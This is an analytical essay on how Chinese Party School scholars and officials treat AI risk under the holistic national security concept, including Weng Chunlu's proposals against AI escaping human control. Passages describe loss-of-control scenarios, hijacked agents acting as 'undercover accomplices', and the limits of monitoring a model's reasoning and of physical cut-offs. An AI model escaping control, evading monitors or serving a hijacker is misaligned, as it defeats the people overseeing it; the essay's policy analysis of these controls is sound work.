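# How Central Party School scholars treat AI under China's holistic national security concept

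## The holistic national security concept and the Central Party School

The Central Party School in Beijing trains the senior officials of the Chinese Communist Party. Its scholars write articles that explain Party doctrine and apply it to new subjects, including artificial intelligence (AI). They frame AI's dangers using the holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观), a doctrine that Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, announced in 2014. The doctrine treats security in many fields, from the armed forces to the food supply, as one system under Party leadership. Its official English name is "a holistic approach to national security", but other translators use "comprehensive national security concept" or "overall national security outlook".

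### What the doctrine holds

Xi set out the concept on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the National Security Commission, a Party body that he chairs. In the official English version of the speech, *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), he argues that China's security problems are wider and more complex than ever before, so the Party has to handle them together. He ranks the people's security first, as the "ultimate goal", and political security second, as the "fundamental task". Economic security comes next, then military, cultural and public security as the means, and finally international security as something to promote.

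In the Chinese text of that list, political security is the *genben* (root) and economic security is the *jichu* (base). Both words can be translated as "foundation", which can confuse English readers. The translators of the 2014 speech used "foundation" for economic security, but when people call political security the foundation of the doctrine, they mean *genben*.

The fullest official statement of the doctrine came eleven years later, on 12 May 2025, when the State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025). It was the first document of its kind that China had made public, according to Goto (2025) in *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security*, a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. The white paper summarizes the doctrine as taking the people's security as the purpose, political security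 as the root, and national interests as the criterion.

On the people's security, the drafters promise to put lives and health first and to protect property and lawful rights. They also write that the Party, the people and the country form "an inseparable whole", and that no attempt to set the people against the Party will succeed.

Political security is, at its core, the security of state power and of the political system, which for China means keeping the Party in government and the socialist system in place. The Information Office calls this the lifeline of national security. In the Chinese text of *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, published in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin describes political security as the highest form of national security and includes ideological security within it. Ideological security here concerns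 the Party's hold over ideas and public discourse.

The third term, national interests, covers state power, again listed first, along with sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, the people's wellbeing and sustainable development.

Together, these points leave no room in the doctrine for a conflict between the Party's security and the public's. If the Party and the people are one body, whatever protects the Party also protects the people. Outside scholars tend to read the priorities more bluntly. The political scientist Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, puts the centrality of "political/regime security" first among the elements that Chinese leaders keep stressing. In AI, for example, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and one that attacks the Party's record would both count as security problems, but on a plain reading of the white paper,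 the second concerns the higher priority.

The doctrine also holds that risks can spread from one field to another. The Information Office wants officials to plan security in every other field from the standpoint of political security, and to stop non-political risks from turning into political ones. The State Council Information Office's *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), the Chinese text of the same white paper, calls this spread "cross-infection" between fields, a term the English version leaves out. Almost any problem could become political in this way. Job losses from automation, for example, would begin as an economic problem, and the white paper lists the relation between technology and employment among the things the state has to balance.

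### Development and security together

In his 2014 speech, Xi called development the foundation of security and security the precondition of development. According to Xi's *Pursue a Holistic Approach to National Security* (2023), he told the Politburo in December 2020 that the Party must plan the two together. By 2025, slogans described them as two wings of one body and two driving wheels.

The Information Office's more substantive additions concern development and security. It writes in the Chinese text that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity and that defending China's right to development is a red line. It also writes that high-quality development is impossible without a high level of security, and that the state must mark out security boundaries and hold them. In an argument over a line of AI research, those who want to speed it up could quote the claims about development, and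 those who want to slow it down could quote the claims about security. The Information Office gives no rule for weighing one against the other.

Near its start, the white paper groups AI with quantum technology and biotechnology as a source of risks that are hard to foresee and may reshape the international security landscape. A passage on economic strength presents AI as a technology in which China must plan ahead, alongside efforts to break its dependence on foreign suppliers. A later passage promises faster legislation on AI, biotechnology and self-driving vehicles. Only one sentence sets out policy on AI as a security field of its own. It gives development and security equal weight and calls for a system to supervise and evaluate AI, as well as protective measures covering people, technology, equipment and management. The sentence names no particular danger, so scholars who want to discuss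 what could go wrong with AI have to identify the dangers themselves.

### How AI joined the list

In 2014 Xi named eleven fields: politics, territory, the armed forces, the economy, culture, society, science and technology, information, ecology, resources and nuclear security. AI was not among them. The white paper lists twenty fields, and AI is the nineteenth, just ahead of data.

Yu Tiejun, a professor of international relations at Peking University, describes how the original eleven security fields became twenty. His article on China's Global Security Initiative, *全球安全倡议* (Yu 2024), lists five additions to the original eleven: overseas interests, biology, outer space, the polar regions and the deep sea. "Information" also became "cyberspace". Finance, food, AI and data were added in a final batch.

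That last batch is hard to date. A Party resolution of November 2021, quoted in English in Wikipedia's *Holistic national security*, lists sixteen fields and leaves AI out, though it ends with "among others". For the list of twenty, Yu cites an official study outline that the Party's propaganda department and the commission's office published in April 2022. If that citation is right, AI became a named field in the winter of 2021–22, well before ChatGPT. A firmer date is January 2024, when the Hong Kong government listed all twenty fields in a consultation paper on new security legislation, according to *中国・香港の最近の「国家安全」関連規制動向* (2024) by the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC.

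AI was added to the list before 2023, so its inclusion does not look like a reaction to chatbots. The timing fits a broader habit of adding new technical domains as they gain importance, and the Information Office says the list will keep changing.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word in all of these phrases is *anquan* (安全), which covers both English "safety" (freedom from accidents and unintended harm) and "security" (protection from someone who intends harm). The reader has to work out from context which is meant.

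The white paper's official translation switches repeatedly between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. It uses "safety" for workplaces and medicines, and "security" for energy and the state. For food, it uses "food and drug safety" when the subject is contamination and "food security" when it is supply. The doctrine's leading phrase, *renmin anquan*, is translated as "the safety of the people" in the preface and "People-Centered Security" in a section heading. Chinese specialists can separate the two ideas when they need to. In the nuclear field, for instance, they have a distinct term, 核安保, for guarding material against theft and sabotage.

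Translators have no such settled habit for AI, so *rengong zhineng anquan* may appear in English as "AI safety" or "AI security". Readers in the field associate "AI safety" with research on systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, and "AI security" with hackers, stolen models and hostile states. Choosing one term therefore attributes a specific concern to the author that the Chinese text often doesn't express. A Chinese article may discuss faulty algorithms and foreign propaganda in the same paragraph because *anquan* covers both. Using "AI safety" throughout a translation can make a text about political control seem to be about misaligned machines, and using "security" throughout can hide a real worry about accidents.

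### The meeting of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, Xi chaired the National Security Commission's first meeting under the Central Committee elected the year before. The official Xinhua account, *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), has one sentence on AI, which says the meeting urged efforts to "safeguard political security" and to "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". The meeting also told officials to prepare for worst-case and extreme scenarios, and adopted two documents, one on early warning of security risks and one on public communication about security.

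Reporters abroad interpreted the meeting more as a warning about the technology itself. The Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) includes both the sentence about "security governance" and a line from the *Beijing Youth Daily* about ensuring "the safety, reliability and ability to control AI". "Security" and "safety" are almost certainly both translations of *anquan* here. The agency also reported the meeting alongside a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which hundreds of scientists and executives had signed that same week.

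Xinhua's account of a meeting of the body that runs security policy mentions AI in the same sentence as political security. This is good evidence that the leadership had AI on its security agenda. It is weaker evidence that the leadership saw AI mainly as a political threat, since the sentence may simply be a list of tasks. The account doesn't mention extinction or machines escaping control. Xinhua attributes the line to the meeting, not to Xi personally, and makes this distinction throughout its report.

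That November, the Ministry of State Security called AI security a new frontier in national security, the Global Times reported in *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023). Xi discussed AI again in speeches in April 2025 and July 2026.

### The School and its publications

The Central Party School began in 1933 as a school for cadres in the Party's Jiangxi base area. It answers directly to the Central Committee. Its courses last from days to months and train ministers, provincial leaders, department heads, county Party secretaries and younger officials whom the Party has marked for promotion. They study Marxist theory, Xi's doctrines and current policy. Party leaders have often run the School. Mao Zedong ran it in the 1940s, Hu Jintao ran it before he became general secretary, and Xi was its president from 2007 to early 2013.

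In March 2018 the Party merged the School with the National Academy of Governance, which had trained civil servants for the State Council since the 1990s. The merged institution uses both names, and its staff often give both in their bylines. Its graduate school awards master's degrees and doctorates, so "a scholar at the Central Party School" may be a senior professor who lectures to ministers or a student in their twenties.

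The School's best-known periodical is *Study Times* (学习时报), a newspaper for officials that began in 1999. The School also publishes an academic journal under its own name and magazines such as *Chinese Cadres Tribune*. Contributors to these publications include officials, School staff, students and outside academics, so readers can infer little about an article's author from the publication alone.

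The author's position is more informative. Xi's speeches set the line, and everyone below him quotes them. A minister writes with the authority of his office, so when Chen writes about national security in *Qiushi*, he is telling a bureaucracy what its work is. School professors lack that authority, but they teach officials, and some advise them, so their articles are a fair guide to how officials learn to understand a doctrine. They still write as individuals, and their views can differ widely from the institution's. Cai Xia taught at the School for years, and the Party expelled her in 2020 after she attacked Xi's rule. Editors at *Study Times* do not speak for the Party either. Deng Yuwen, the paper's deputy editor, lost his post after arguing in the *Financial Times* in 2013 that China should abandon North Korea.

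A doctoral student's paper carries even less authority, and the most detailed treatment of AI accidents in this literature, Weng Chunlu's 2025 paper, is by a doctoral student at the School. Such a paper is evidence of what a junior author can publish and which vocabulary editors expect, but not of what the leadership has decided or even what the author's teachers think. Shared phrases prove little, because students repeat Xi's wording on security by convention. The useful parts are those where an author defines a term the leaders left vague or proposes a measure that no official document contains.

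An article by an outside academic in a School publication is evidence of its author's views and of what the editors were willing to print. Occasionally, such an article gains wide political influence. In May 1978, an essay in the School's internal bulletin, *Theoretical Trends*, argued that practice is the sole criterion for testing truth, and it later helped weaken Maoist orthodoxy. Hu Fuming, who taught philosophy at Nanjing University, wrote the first draft. The essay became influential because Hu Yaobang, then running the School day to day, approved it and national newspapers printed it over the next two days.

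## AI as a risk to technological, data, political and military security

Tang Aijun, an associate professor in the School's department of Marxism, published a long essay on AI and political security in the journal *Socialism Studies* in May 2019. Searches under School bylines found only Weng's paper on AI and technological, data or military security, though others may exist. Ministers, regulators and scholars at other institutions have written a lot about those three fields, but the School's teachers may not share their views.

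China's National Security Law, as Tang quotes it in *Ideological Security as National Security*, defines national security as a condition in which the state's major interests are relatively free from internal and external threats, plus the ability to keep them so. Tang defines ideological security by replacing these major interests with a single one, the official ideology, and other fields of security can be defined the same way. Because the definition includes the ability to stay secure, a country that nobody is attacking can still be insecure if it could not withstand an attack.

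### Technological security

Technological security concerns China's capacity to develop the technologies it depends on. Large AI models need advanced chips and specialized software, much of which comes from foreign companies. Foreign governments can cut off that supply. If they did, Chinese developers would fall behind, and so would the industries that use their models.

Yang Jianlei's *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?* (2026), an essay in the Party magazine *Red Flag Manuscripts*, describes China's weak points in AI: high-end training chips, an immature domestic ecosystem of hardware and software, and deep-learning frameworks that foreign technology giants dominate. Yang worries more about Chinese researchers' habit of improving on approaches that others pioneered. They have been good at this, but most of the core theory came from the West. Yang also thinks foreign pressure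 may help by forcing Chinese engineers to find methods that use less computing power.

In a September 2026 article for the magazine *China Cyberspace*, Chen, the minister of state security, blames other governments more directly, accusing them of using entity lists, technology controls, industry standards and closed-source products to hold other countries back. Wang Lihong, an official at China's internet regulator, also includes "technological hegemony" in a list of five AI risks, reported by 太原新闻网 in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang adds that some countries produce false test reports to discredit foreign models. In all of these complaints, the danger comes from how other states use their lead in AI, so eliminating faults in AI systems would not reduce it.

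### Data security

Chen's article indicates that data security protects important state data, commercial secrets and citizens' personal information. He says AI exposes this information in several ways. Foreign intelligence agencies use automated crawlers, data mining and profiling to collect information about China, and Chinese users give away sensitive material when they type it into foreign AI products.

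Chen also warns about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in China in early 2026 under the nickname "lobster", can run commands and open files. Chen says outsiders could remotely exploit such tools' permissions. Wang likewise warns that a hijacked agent can turn from a capable assistant into an "undercover accomplice". This worry is more specific than leaked data in general, because the agent can act on what it finds.

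### Political security and Tang Aijun's essay

In an essay about resisting Western ideas, Tang argues that scholars should treat ideology as a matter of national security strategy rather than propaganda. Some scholars classify it under cultural security, which Tang considers incomplete at best. Ideology gives a government the legitimacy it needs, meaning the public's belief that its institutions are the right ones. Tang takes this definition of legitimacy from the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset.

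Tang judges the security of the official ideology by whether it guides other currents of thought and has a practical effect on politics and the economy, whether most people identify with it, and whether the rulers control the institutions that spread it. Tang argues that its security does not depend on the rulers' opinion or on whether its ideas are true. A government could control every newspaper and still persuade few readers.

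Tang attributes the external threat to Western states that promote "universal values" such as freedom, democracy and human rights. On this account, the West presents its own values as everyone's. Chinese people who accept them come to judge Chinese institutions by a standard those institutions fail, because it includes private ownership, competing parties and elections. Belief in the system weakens, and eventually the Party's hold on power does too. Tang finds this pattern in neoliberal economics, which undermines public ownership, and in the Western model of electoral democracy, which undermines one-party rule. The idea that human rights override sovereignty then gives outsiders an excuse to interfere.

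Tang's argument is weakest where it moves from values to institutions. Tang says that accepting the values leads "inevitably" to accepting the institutions, and Tang's only reason is that the values point toward a particular kind of state. But someone can want freer speech without wanting to privatize the steelworks.

Tang blames domestic causes as well as foreigners, arguing that market reforms gave Chinese people different interests, and so different ideas, and made many of them more materialistic. Tang even concedes that the official ideology caused its own crisis before 1978 by losing touch with reality.

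Tang wants Party theorists to explain China's development convincingly in Chinese terms, so that words like "authoritarianism" do not frame the discussion. Tang also wants scholars to criticize universal values and promote the Party's "core socialist values" instead. Officials would be accountable for ideological work, and an early-warning system would monitor public discussion, alert the Party and government, and prompt a quick response. Its indicators would include Western influence, trust in the Party's governance, identification with its leaders, political rumors, complaints and "radical comments". Complaints are a poor indicator because officials can reduce them by discouraging people from complaining, without raising trust.

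Tang's argument does not involve AI. A chatbot would fit Tang's category of "ideology-related factors", which covers the platforms and institutions that spread ideas, but the discussion of threats is almost entirely about the ideas themselves. Writers elsewhere have since applied much the same framework to AI, though they did not necessarily take it from Tang.

Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan of the China University of Mining and Technology argue in *The Logic of AI's Influence on Political Security and Its Risk Governance* that when algorithms choose what people see, human gatekeeping can fail. Some users then drift away from mainstream ideology, and the public identifies less with the political system. Zhang and Xu want people to check the algorithms' recommendations. The risk they describe doesn't require a hostile foreign power, which departs from Tang's main account. Chen, however, says hostile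 forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to produce political rumors cheaply and in bulk, in a country where AI products have more than 500 million users.

*Study Times* has also published on the subject, but it is easy to read too much into its articles. In May 2026 it ran a long essay by Zhang Donggang, Party secretary of Renmin University, that discussed AI and China's "autonomous knowledge system". Introvigne, in *Magnifica Humanitas and Xi Jinping's Thought on AI*, takes any such essay in the newspaper as a signal that the Party is setting an ideological line. The Common Sense's *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* similarly treats another *Study Times* article as the ideological framework for AI that promotes Party values. Both may be right about the direction of policy, but Zhang was writing as an outsider and not on the School's behalf.

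### Military security

Military security protects the armed forces' ability to deter an attack or win if deterrence fails. AI can threaten that ability by making an opponent faster. Zhu, in *AI Empowerment of National Security*, cites American exercises in which AI systems cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from several hours to less than a minute. Chen argues that whoever perceives, judges and strikes more precisely holds the initiative on the battlefield.

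A country's own AI systems can also endanger it. Zhu, who writes on defense technology, warns that deep neural networks are "black boxes" whose reasoning people cannot inspect, and that several AI agents working together may behave in ways nobody predicted. He recommends explainable AI and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Among School texts, only Weng's student paper gives a military example, a drone that misidentifies its target. Such errors are harder to prevent when an army wants to match a one-minute strike, because a person has very little time to check the target.

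### Linked nodes instead of separate fields

These fields overlap a good deal. According to Lau (2025), Xiao Xi of Jilin University argues that AI blurs the lines between information, cognitive and physical warfare, so a fake video could belong to the military field as easily as the political one.

Zhang Zhenyuan (Southwest University of Political Science and Law) and Zhang Fuli (Guangxi Normal University) argue in *Systemic Risk Governance for Artificial Intelligence Development* (2024) against regulating AI risks by type. They say that researchers who study each type separately have no common measure, and can't weigh a public-safety problem against a national-security one or combine the responses to internal and external risks. They propose treating each risk as a node in a network, and paying more attention to how AI connects with other systems than to what a given technology does. A simple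 scheduling program used by hospitals, railways and power stations could then deserve more attention than an advanced model that isn't connected to other systems.

Tang and the two Zhangs both start from the idea that security in one field affects security in the others. Tang uses it to raise the standing of ideology, while the Zhangs use it to argue against sorting risks into types at all. The Zhangs' reading seems more useful for AI, because the same model may write poems and control machinery. To rank nodes, though, a regulator would still have to estimate how likely each one is to fail and how much damage would spread from it.

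### A foreign chatbot in all four fields

If an engineer at a Chinese shipyard pastes a delivery schedule into an American chatbot to tidy it up, the schedule ends up on a foreign company's server, which is the data leak Chen warns about. If the yard builds warships, the leak is also a military problem, because a foreign intelligence service that obtained the schedule could estimate when the ships will enter service. If the engineer's colleagues start using the chatbot too, the yard could come to rely on a product that its maker or the American government can withdraw. The engineer may also trust the chatbot on Chinese history because it handled the schedule well, and its answers may use the Western vocabulary that Tang wants to displace.

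The concept is useful here because no single office would see the whole chain. A data regulator would find one leaked document, and a naval officer might never hear of it. *A Reshaped World?*, CSIS's translation of an article on ChatGPT by scholars at Huaqiao University, similarly links leadership in AI to productivity, the power to set standards and control over information. Fu Xiaoqiang of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, would go further. According to Lau's summary, Fu wants a data platform that links the security fields and uses AI to monitor them around the clock.

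A student who wants help with a poem raises concerns in the same four fields as the engineer. The student's words also go to a foreign server, the student comes to rely on a foreign product and may absorb its view of history, and a foreign agency could in principle use the chats to profile a future army officer. An official would worry more about the shipyard because of how sensitive the document is and how likely someone hostile is to get it, but the list of fields includes neither factor.

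### Whether a concept this broad can set priorities

In his introduction to the English translation of Tang's essay, Jude Blanchette criticizes the holistic concept as a "highly expansionist political-ideological construct" that now covers nearly all policymaking. If almost everything is a security matter, the label does little to help officials decide what to do first. As a small example of the concept's breadth, Lau notes that the Ministry of State Security has warned citizens that careless use of scanning apps could breach state security.

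Xi made a similar complaint in Shanghai in July 2026, when he called on states to oppose the overstretching of national security in AI. Xinhua connected the speech to technical barriers and the politicization of scientific cooperation. Xi was evidently thinking of foreign restrictions, but his complaint would apply just as well to China's own holistic national security concept, which covers twenty fields.

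In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. A vague concept of security may serve that purpose better than a precise one, since more people can see their own work as part of it. It also leaves room for newer concerns. A scholar at Tongji University, for example, has argued for classifying existential risks from AI as a national security issue, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*.

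Defenders of the concept can reply that it sets a priority by ranking political security first, but only one of the two lists of AI risks fits this reply. Chen's six risks begin with political security and end with military affairs. Wang's list, from less than two weeks earlier, begins with the technical fragility of AI models, has no separate item for political security, and puts harmful content under misuse. The order of a list is weak evidence of a ranking, but if the rule guided how officials sort AI risks, one would expect both lists to reflect it.

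The rule also ranks fields of security, while officials mostly have to choose between specific cases. Few officials would put a chatbot's rude poem about a Party leader ahead of an AI-assisted attack on a power station. They could justify putting the attack first by saying that a long blackout would become political too, but anyone could use the same argument for the risk they care about most, so the rule no longer settles priorities.

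Chinese institutions that do rank AI risks use other criteria. A major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In *Accelerate the Building of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System* (2026), Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, traces risks through a system's life, from data collection and training to use and maintenance. Zhang wants strict testing and continuous monitoring for high-risk applications and lighter rules for the rest. This approach could treat the shipyard's chatbot and the student's differently, but someone would first have to decide what counts as high risk.

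## Bottom-line thinking and Weng Chunlu's design for worst-case AI accidents

One way to decide what counts as high risk is to start from the worst possible outcome. Party officials call this bottom-line thinking (底线思维). The Chinese word *dixian* means the lowest level someone will accept and, by extension, a line that nobody may cross. It doesn't mean a final result or a profit figure, as "bottom line" does in English.

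### Planning from the worst case

In December 2013 Xi told an economic conference that officials should prepare for the bad outcome in everything and work toward the best one, according to the Party's 2020 collection of his remarks on risk. For example, they had to keep growth from falling below its floor, trim excessive promises, and watch local debt, shadow banking and protests. By April 2014 he was applying the phrase to national security.

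Xi came closest to defining bottom-line thinking in January 2018, when he compared the country to a barrel, which holds less water if one stave is short and none if there is a hole in its base. He said officials should guard against every risk, but mainly against those that could delay or interrupt China's "great rejuvenation", his term for its return to national strength. He called this the fundamental meaning of bottom-line thinking. He judged risks by how much they could destroy and didn't mention how likely they were.

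Bottom-line thinking predates Xi. Kong Cuiping (2022), of Nanjing University's philosophy department, traces it to Mao, who based policy on the worst possibility while staying confident of winning. A study sheet from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gives three steps for the method: set a minimum goal, plan for the worst case, and aim for the best result. It also lists bottom-line thinking among the five main ways of thinking in the holistic national security concept.

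In January 2019 Xi gave a speech on the subject to ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School. He told them to watch for "black swans" and "grey rhinos", two terms from Western books on risk. A black swan is a shock that nobody foresaw. A grey rhino is a large threat in plain view that people neglect. The state broadcaster's English report, CGTN's *Xi urges major risk prevention to ensure healthy economy, social stability* (2019), called both "unexpected". This obscures a difference in responsibility, since officials can more fairly be blamed for ignoring a grey rhino than for missing a black swan.

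In the same speech, according to the official summary in CSIS's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, Xi wanted an early-warning system for technological security and faster legislation on AI, gene editing, self-driving vehicles and several other technologies. Hunan Daily (2021) reported that in January 2021 he told another class of senior officials to keep to bottom-line thinking and be ready for harder times, then turned immediately to the unity of political security, the people's security and national interests.

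Xi also uses "bottom line" to mean a limit. In May 2019 he told police officials that defending the Party's long-term rule and the socialist system was a bottom line that could not move, according to a Lanzhou University collection of his security remarks. An official might therefore hear the phrase as advice about floods and bank failures or as a reminder that the Party must stay in power.

Ordinary risk assessment instead multiplies the harm by its probability. Suppose a flood would cost a city 10 billion yuan and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 10 million yuan a year, and a planner who goes by expected loss would spend no more than that on prevention. A planner using bottom-line thinking would first ask whether the city could recover. If it could not, the planner would prepare for the flood even if the defenses cost more than 10 million yuan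 a year.

Xi doesn't reject the first method, since in the 2019 speech he also told officials to set up mechanisms for assessing the risks of their decisions. But the summary gives no guidance on how much to spend guarding against a terrible but very unlikely disaster, and this gap matters a good deal for AI.

### Weng's "Chernobyl"

In February 2025 Xi told the Politburo that public safety work should shift toward prevention, and named AI among the areas that needed it. That April, Weng Chunlu, then a doctoral student in the School's department of politics and law, submitted a paper to *China Soft Science*. The journal published it in June as *From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance*.

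Weng asks how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". He takes his framework from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that modern societies produce dangers through their own progress. Nuclear power, an achievement of modern science, made the 1986 disaster possible. Weng thinks AI could also lead to disaster, and complains that other scholars treat it as an ordinary social problem.

Weng also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned that an AI system past a critical level of capability might improve itself faster than people could control it. Weng's version of that level is the safety threshold, the point in a system's development after which people can no longer control its risks.

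Weng sorts the dangers into Xi's two categories, black swans and grey rhinos. The black swans are errors that nobody could have predicted, such as a medical system that makes a fatal diagnosis for reasons no one can trace. The grey rhinos include racial bias in face recognition and social media feeds that only show people what they already like. People saw these problems early, but companies were making money and users got used to them, which Weng compares to slowly boiling a frog.

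Weng traces both kinds of danger to two features of AI. The first is that people and machines can't follow each other's reasoning. A diagnostic system trained on millions of cases may treat a rare symptom as decisive, and the doctor can't see why. Nor can the system explain the ethical trade-offs in its advice. Weng expects people in this position to swing between obeying the machine blindly and distrusting everything it does.

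The second feature is that people can't undo automated decisions. A self-driving car may identify a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second. If a sensor is wrong, the car acts on the error before anyone can step in. Small errors can then grow, because a system that learns from its own results may reinforce a mistake, and several systems working together may behave in ways none of them would alone.

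### From two stages to four

Weng says governments usually handle risk in two stages, "process" and "outcome". In the first, officials decide whether to act while a danger is developing. In the second, they choose measures to fit the harm they expect. He thinks this leaves out who or what caused the danger, and what happens after the harm is done. He proposes four stages instead: agent, process, outcome, and process again.

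Weng uses "agent" in two senses. In his criticism of existing rules on biotechnology and data, the agents are the laboratories and companies that ought to bear responsibility, but when he discusses AI, he mostly means the characteristics of the system itself. Because a regulator can fine a company but not an algorithm, it would need to keep the two senses separate.

Each step from one stage to the next has a "benchmark", or guiding principle. Transparency is the benchmark for the step from agent to process. If a medical system recommends the wrong treatment, the data supplier, the engineers or the hospital may be at fault, and often all three have made small errors. Weng wants independent auditors to trace a system's decisions using standard tools, without requiring companies to publish their source code. Each system would also show users what it is about to do and why, and every piece of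 data would carry a record of its source and past uses.

Prevention covers the step from process to outcome and includes most of the proposals for extreme accidents. Weng's worst case is an AI system that escapes human control and causes values, science and social order to collapse together. He wants designers to treat such scenarios as certain rather than unlikely.

Weng's technical defenses begin with continuous monitoring of the system's reasoning as well as its output. Developers would build in an ethics check that the system can't bypass. Critical systems would also have a physical cut-off, separate from the software, that works like a circuit breaker. Weng sums up the aim as a system stamped with "loss of control means self-destruction".

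The legal measures are stricter. Models that can write code on their own would go into a high-danger class and face monthly audits. Companies whose robots can act in the physical world would pay a deposit proportional to the most damage the robots could do. If any region detected an extreme risk in one system, authorities could freeze the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide until each passed a safety assessment. Developers would bear lifelong liability for extreme accidents.

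Weng also wants backups that differ from one another. Developers would offer at least three technically distinct solutions for each point of failure, and outside testers would choose the best combination. This is one of his better ideas, because three copies of the same safety program are likely to share the same bug.

The last benchmark, blocking, covers the step from outcome back to process. Weng takes it from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that technology must not endanger the conditions in which later generations will live. The harms he lists are energy use, "ethical debt" such as biometric data that a future AI might decrypt and abuse, and the loss of human work. His remedies include a tax on energy-intensive systems, compensation for harm done by earlier versions of a product, retraining funds, and a minimum share of human teachers in kindergartens.

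Weng's strangest proposal, in his conclusion, is that society consider keeping a group of people in critical fields who live entirely apart from AI, so that no system could learn how they think. These people would be humanity's last "weapon" against AI. He borrows the idea from the "Wallfacers" in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* (they first appear in its sequel), who keep their plans in their heads because an alien enemy can observe everything else. Weng admits that this sounds like science fiction.

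### A city management system in four stages

Weng twice uses a city management system as an example. Combining those passages with his other measures gives a rough picture of the whole design.

Suppose a city gives an AI system control of its traffic lights, water pumps and power supply. At the agent stage, before the system starts work, outside auditors test how it reaches decisions, and the city records who built it and who supplied the data.

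Then, in the process stage, the system closes a main road because it wrongly predicts a flood. The control room's screen shows the decision and the reason for it, so an operator can correct the mistake. Auditors trace the data to find out whether the live readings or the historical records were wrong.

If the system does not respond to the correction and starts shutting down pumps, the city has reached the outcome stage. Staff use the physical cut-off, and an older, basic offline program keeps water and electricity running. Other cities freeze the same pump controls in their own systems until they have tested them.

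The second process stage starts once the water supply is restored. The developers are still liable, and the city must check whether it still employs enough engineers who can run the pumps by hand. Weng wants developers to reserve some steps for people so that they keep these skills.

The example makes the fourth stage look neater than it is. Weng justifies this stage by noting that harm continues after an accident, but most of his measures for it address effects that would occur without one. The city's system would use electricity and replace engineers even if it ran perfectly. These concerns are reasonable, but they belong in a general AI policy, and addressing them would do little to prevent an accident like Chernobyl.

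### How the paper relates to the holistic concept

Weng's work connects to the holistic national security concept through bottom-line thinking, his field of national security policy and law, and his funding, a major state grant for research on modernizing China's national security law. He never names the concept, however. His argument leaves out the Party, and he mentions ideology only when summarizing another scholar's work on ChatGPT.

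The paper shows that not everyone at the School treats AI mainly as a threat to political security, since Weng's worst case is a disaster for humanity in general. Unlike Xi, who tells officials to concentrate on risks that could interrupt China's rise, Weng names no national goal by which to rank his disasters.

### Certain disasters and unknown costs

The paper is conceptual. Weng reports no experiments, and he does not test his measures or estimate costs. He usually supports a proposal with a comparison, for example to fire exits or prenatal screening. These comparisons explain his proposals but do not show that they would work.

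The most troublesome rule is the one about treating extreme cases as certain. In the flood example, a probability of one would raise the expected loss from 10 million yuan to 10 billion. If the loss is the collapse of society, almost any defense is justified. That includes monthly audits, but also the worldwide freeze and having people live apart from AI, and the rule gives no way to decide which to fund first. It also leaves out the patients who would die because a hospital had to switch off a useful diagnostic system.

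Weng could reply that nuclear engineers do something similar when they assume that a major cooling pipe will break and build the plant to survive it. But they choose a particular pipe and can calculate the pressure that follows, while Weng's collapse of "values, science and social order" is too vague to design against. His rule also excludes the kind of weighing that two of his own proposals require, which are giving riskier systems more backups and adjusting safety limits to balance safety against efficiency.

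Monitoring is the next difficulty, because the self-destruct idea only works if someone can tell that a system is escaping control. Weng expects to detect this by scanning the system's underlying reasoning, yet he blames AI accidents on people's inability to follow that reasoning. Researchers have made progress on reading a model's internal activity, but they still can't fully explain how a large model reaches its decisions. Until they can, Weng's physical cut-off matters more than his monitoring, and staff may not use the cut-off until the damage is visible.

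Chernobyl shows that shutting a system down in an emergency can make an accident worse. Weng doesn't discuss how the accident happened, though the details would have helped his case for transparency. The operators were running a safety test, and nobody had properly warned them of a flaw in the control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods' graphite tips briefly increased the reaction instead of stopping it. A city that disconnects its AI system in a hurry could also make things worse, for example by stopping every pump at once. Weng's offline program is a sensible answer if staff practice switching to it.

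The legal measures need more work too. Nearly every leading general-purpose model can now write code, so Weng's high-danger class would include most of the industry. His deposits apply to robots, although a program that attacks power stations could do far more damage than a robot arm. Lifelong liability might make developers more careful, but Weng says investigators often can't trace an AI error to one responsible party. He also names no institution that could order a worldwide freeze.

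### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap*, which doesn't discuss Weng, that people should stop modeling AI governance on nuclear controls. They criticize, among others, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who looked to nuclear arms control for ways to prevent an AI arms race, and the UN secretary-general's call for an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

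Su and Jia think the comparison between nuclear technology and AI starts from a weak similarity, which is that each stands out from other technologies of its time. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a limited range of uses, while AI spreads through open-source software and its uses depend on whoever adopts it. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they don't know where all of it is. With AI, Su and Jia write, neither regulators nor developers know what might go wrong. Central control suits nuclear technology much better than AI for this reason.

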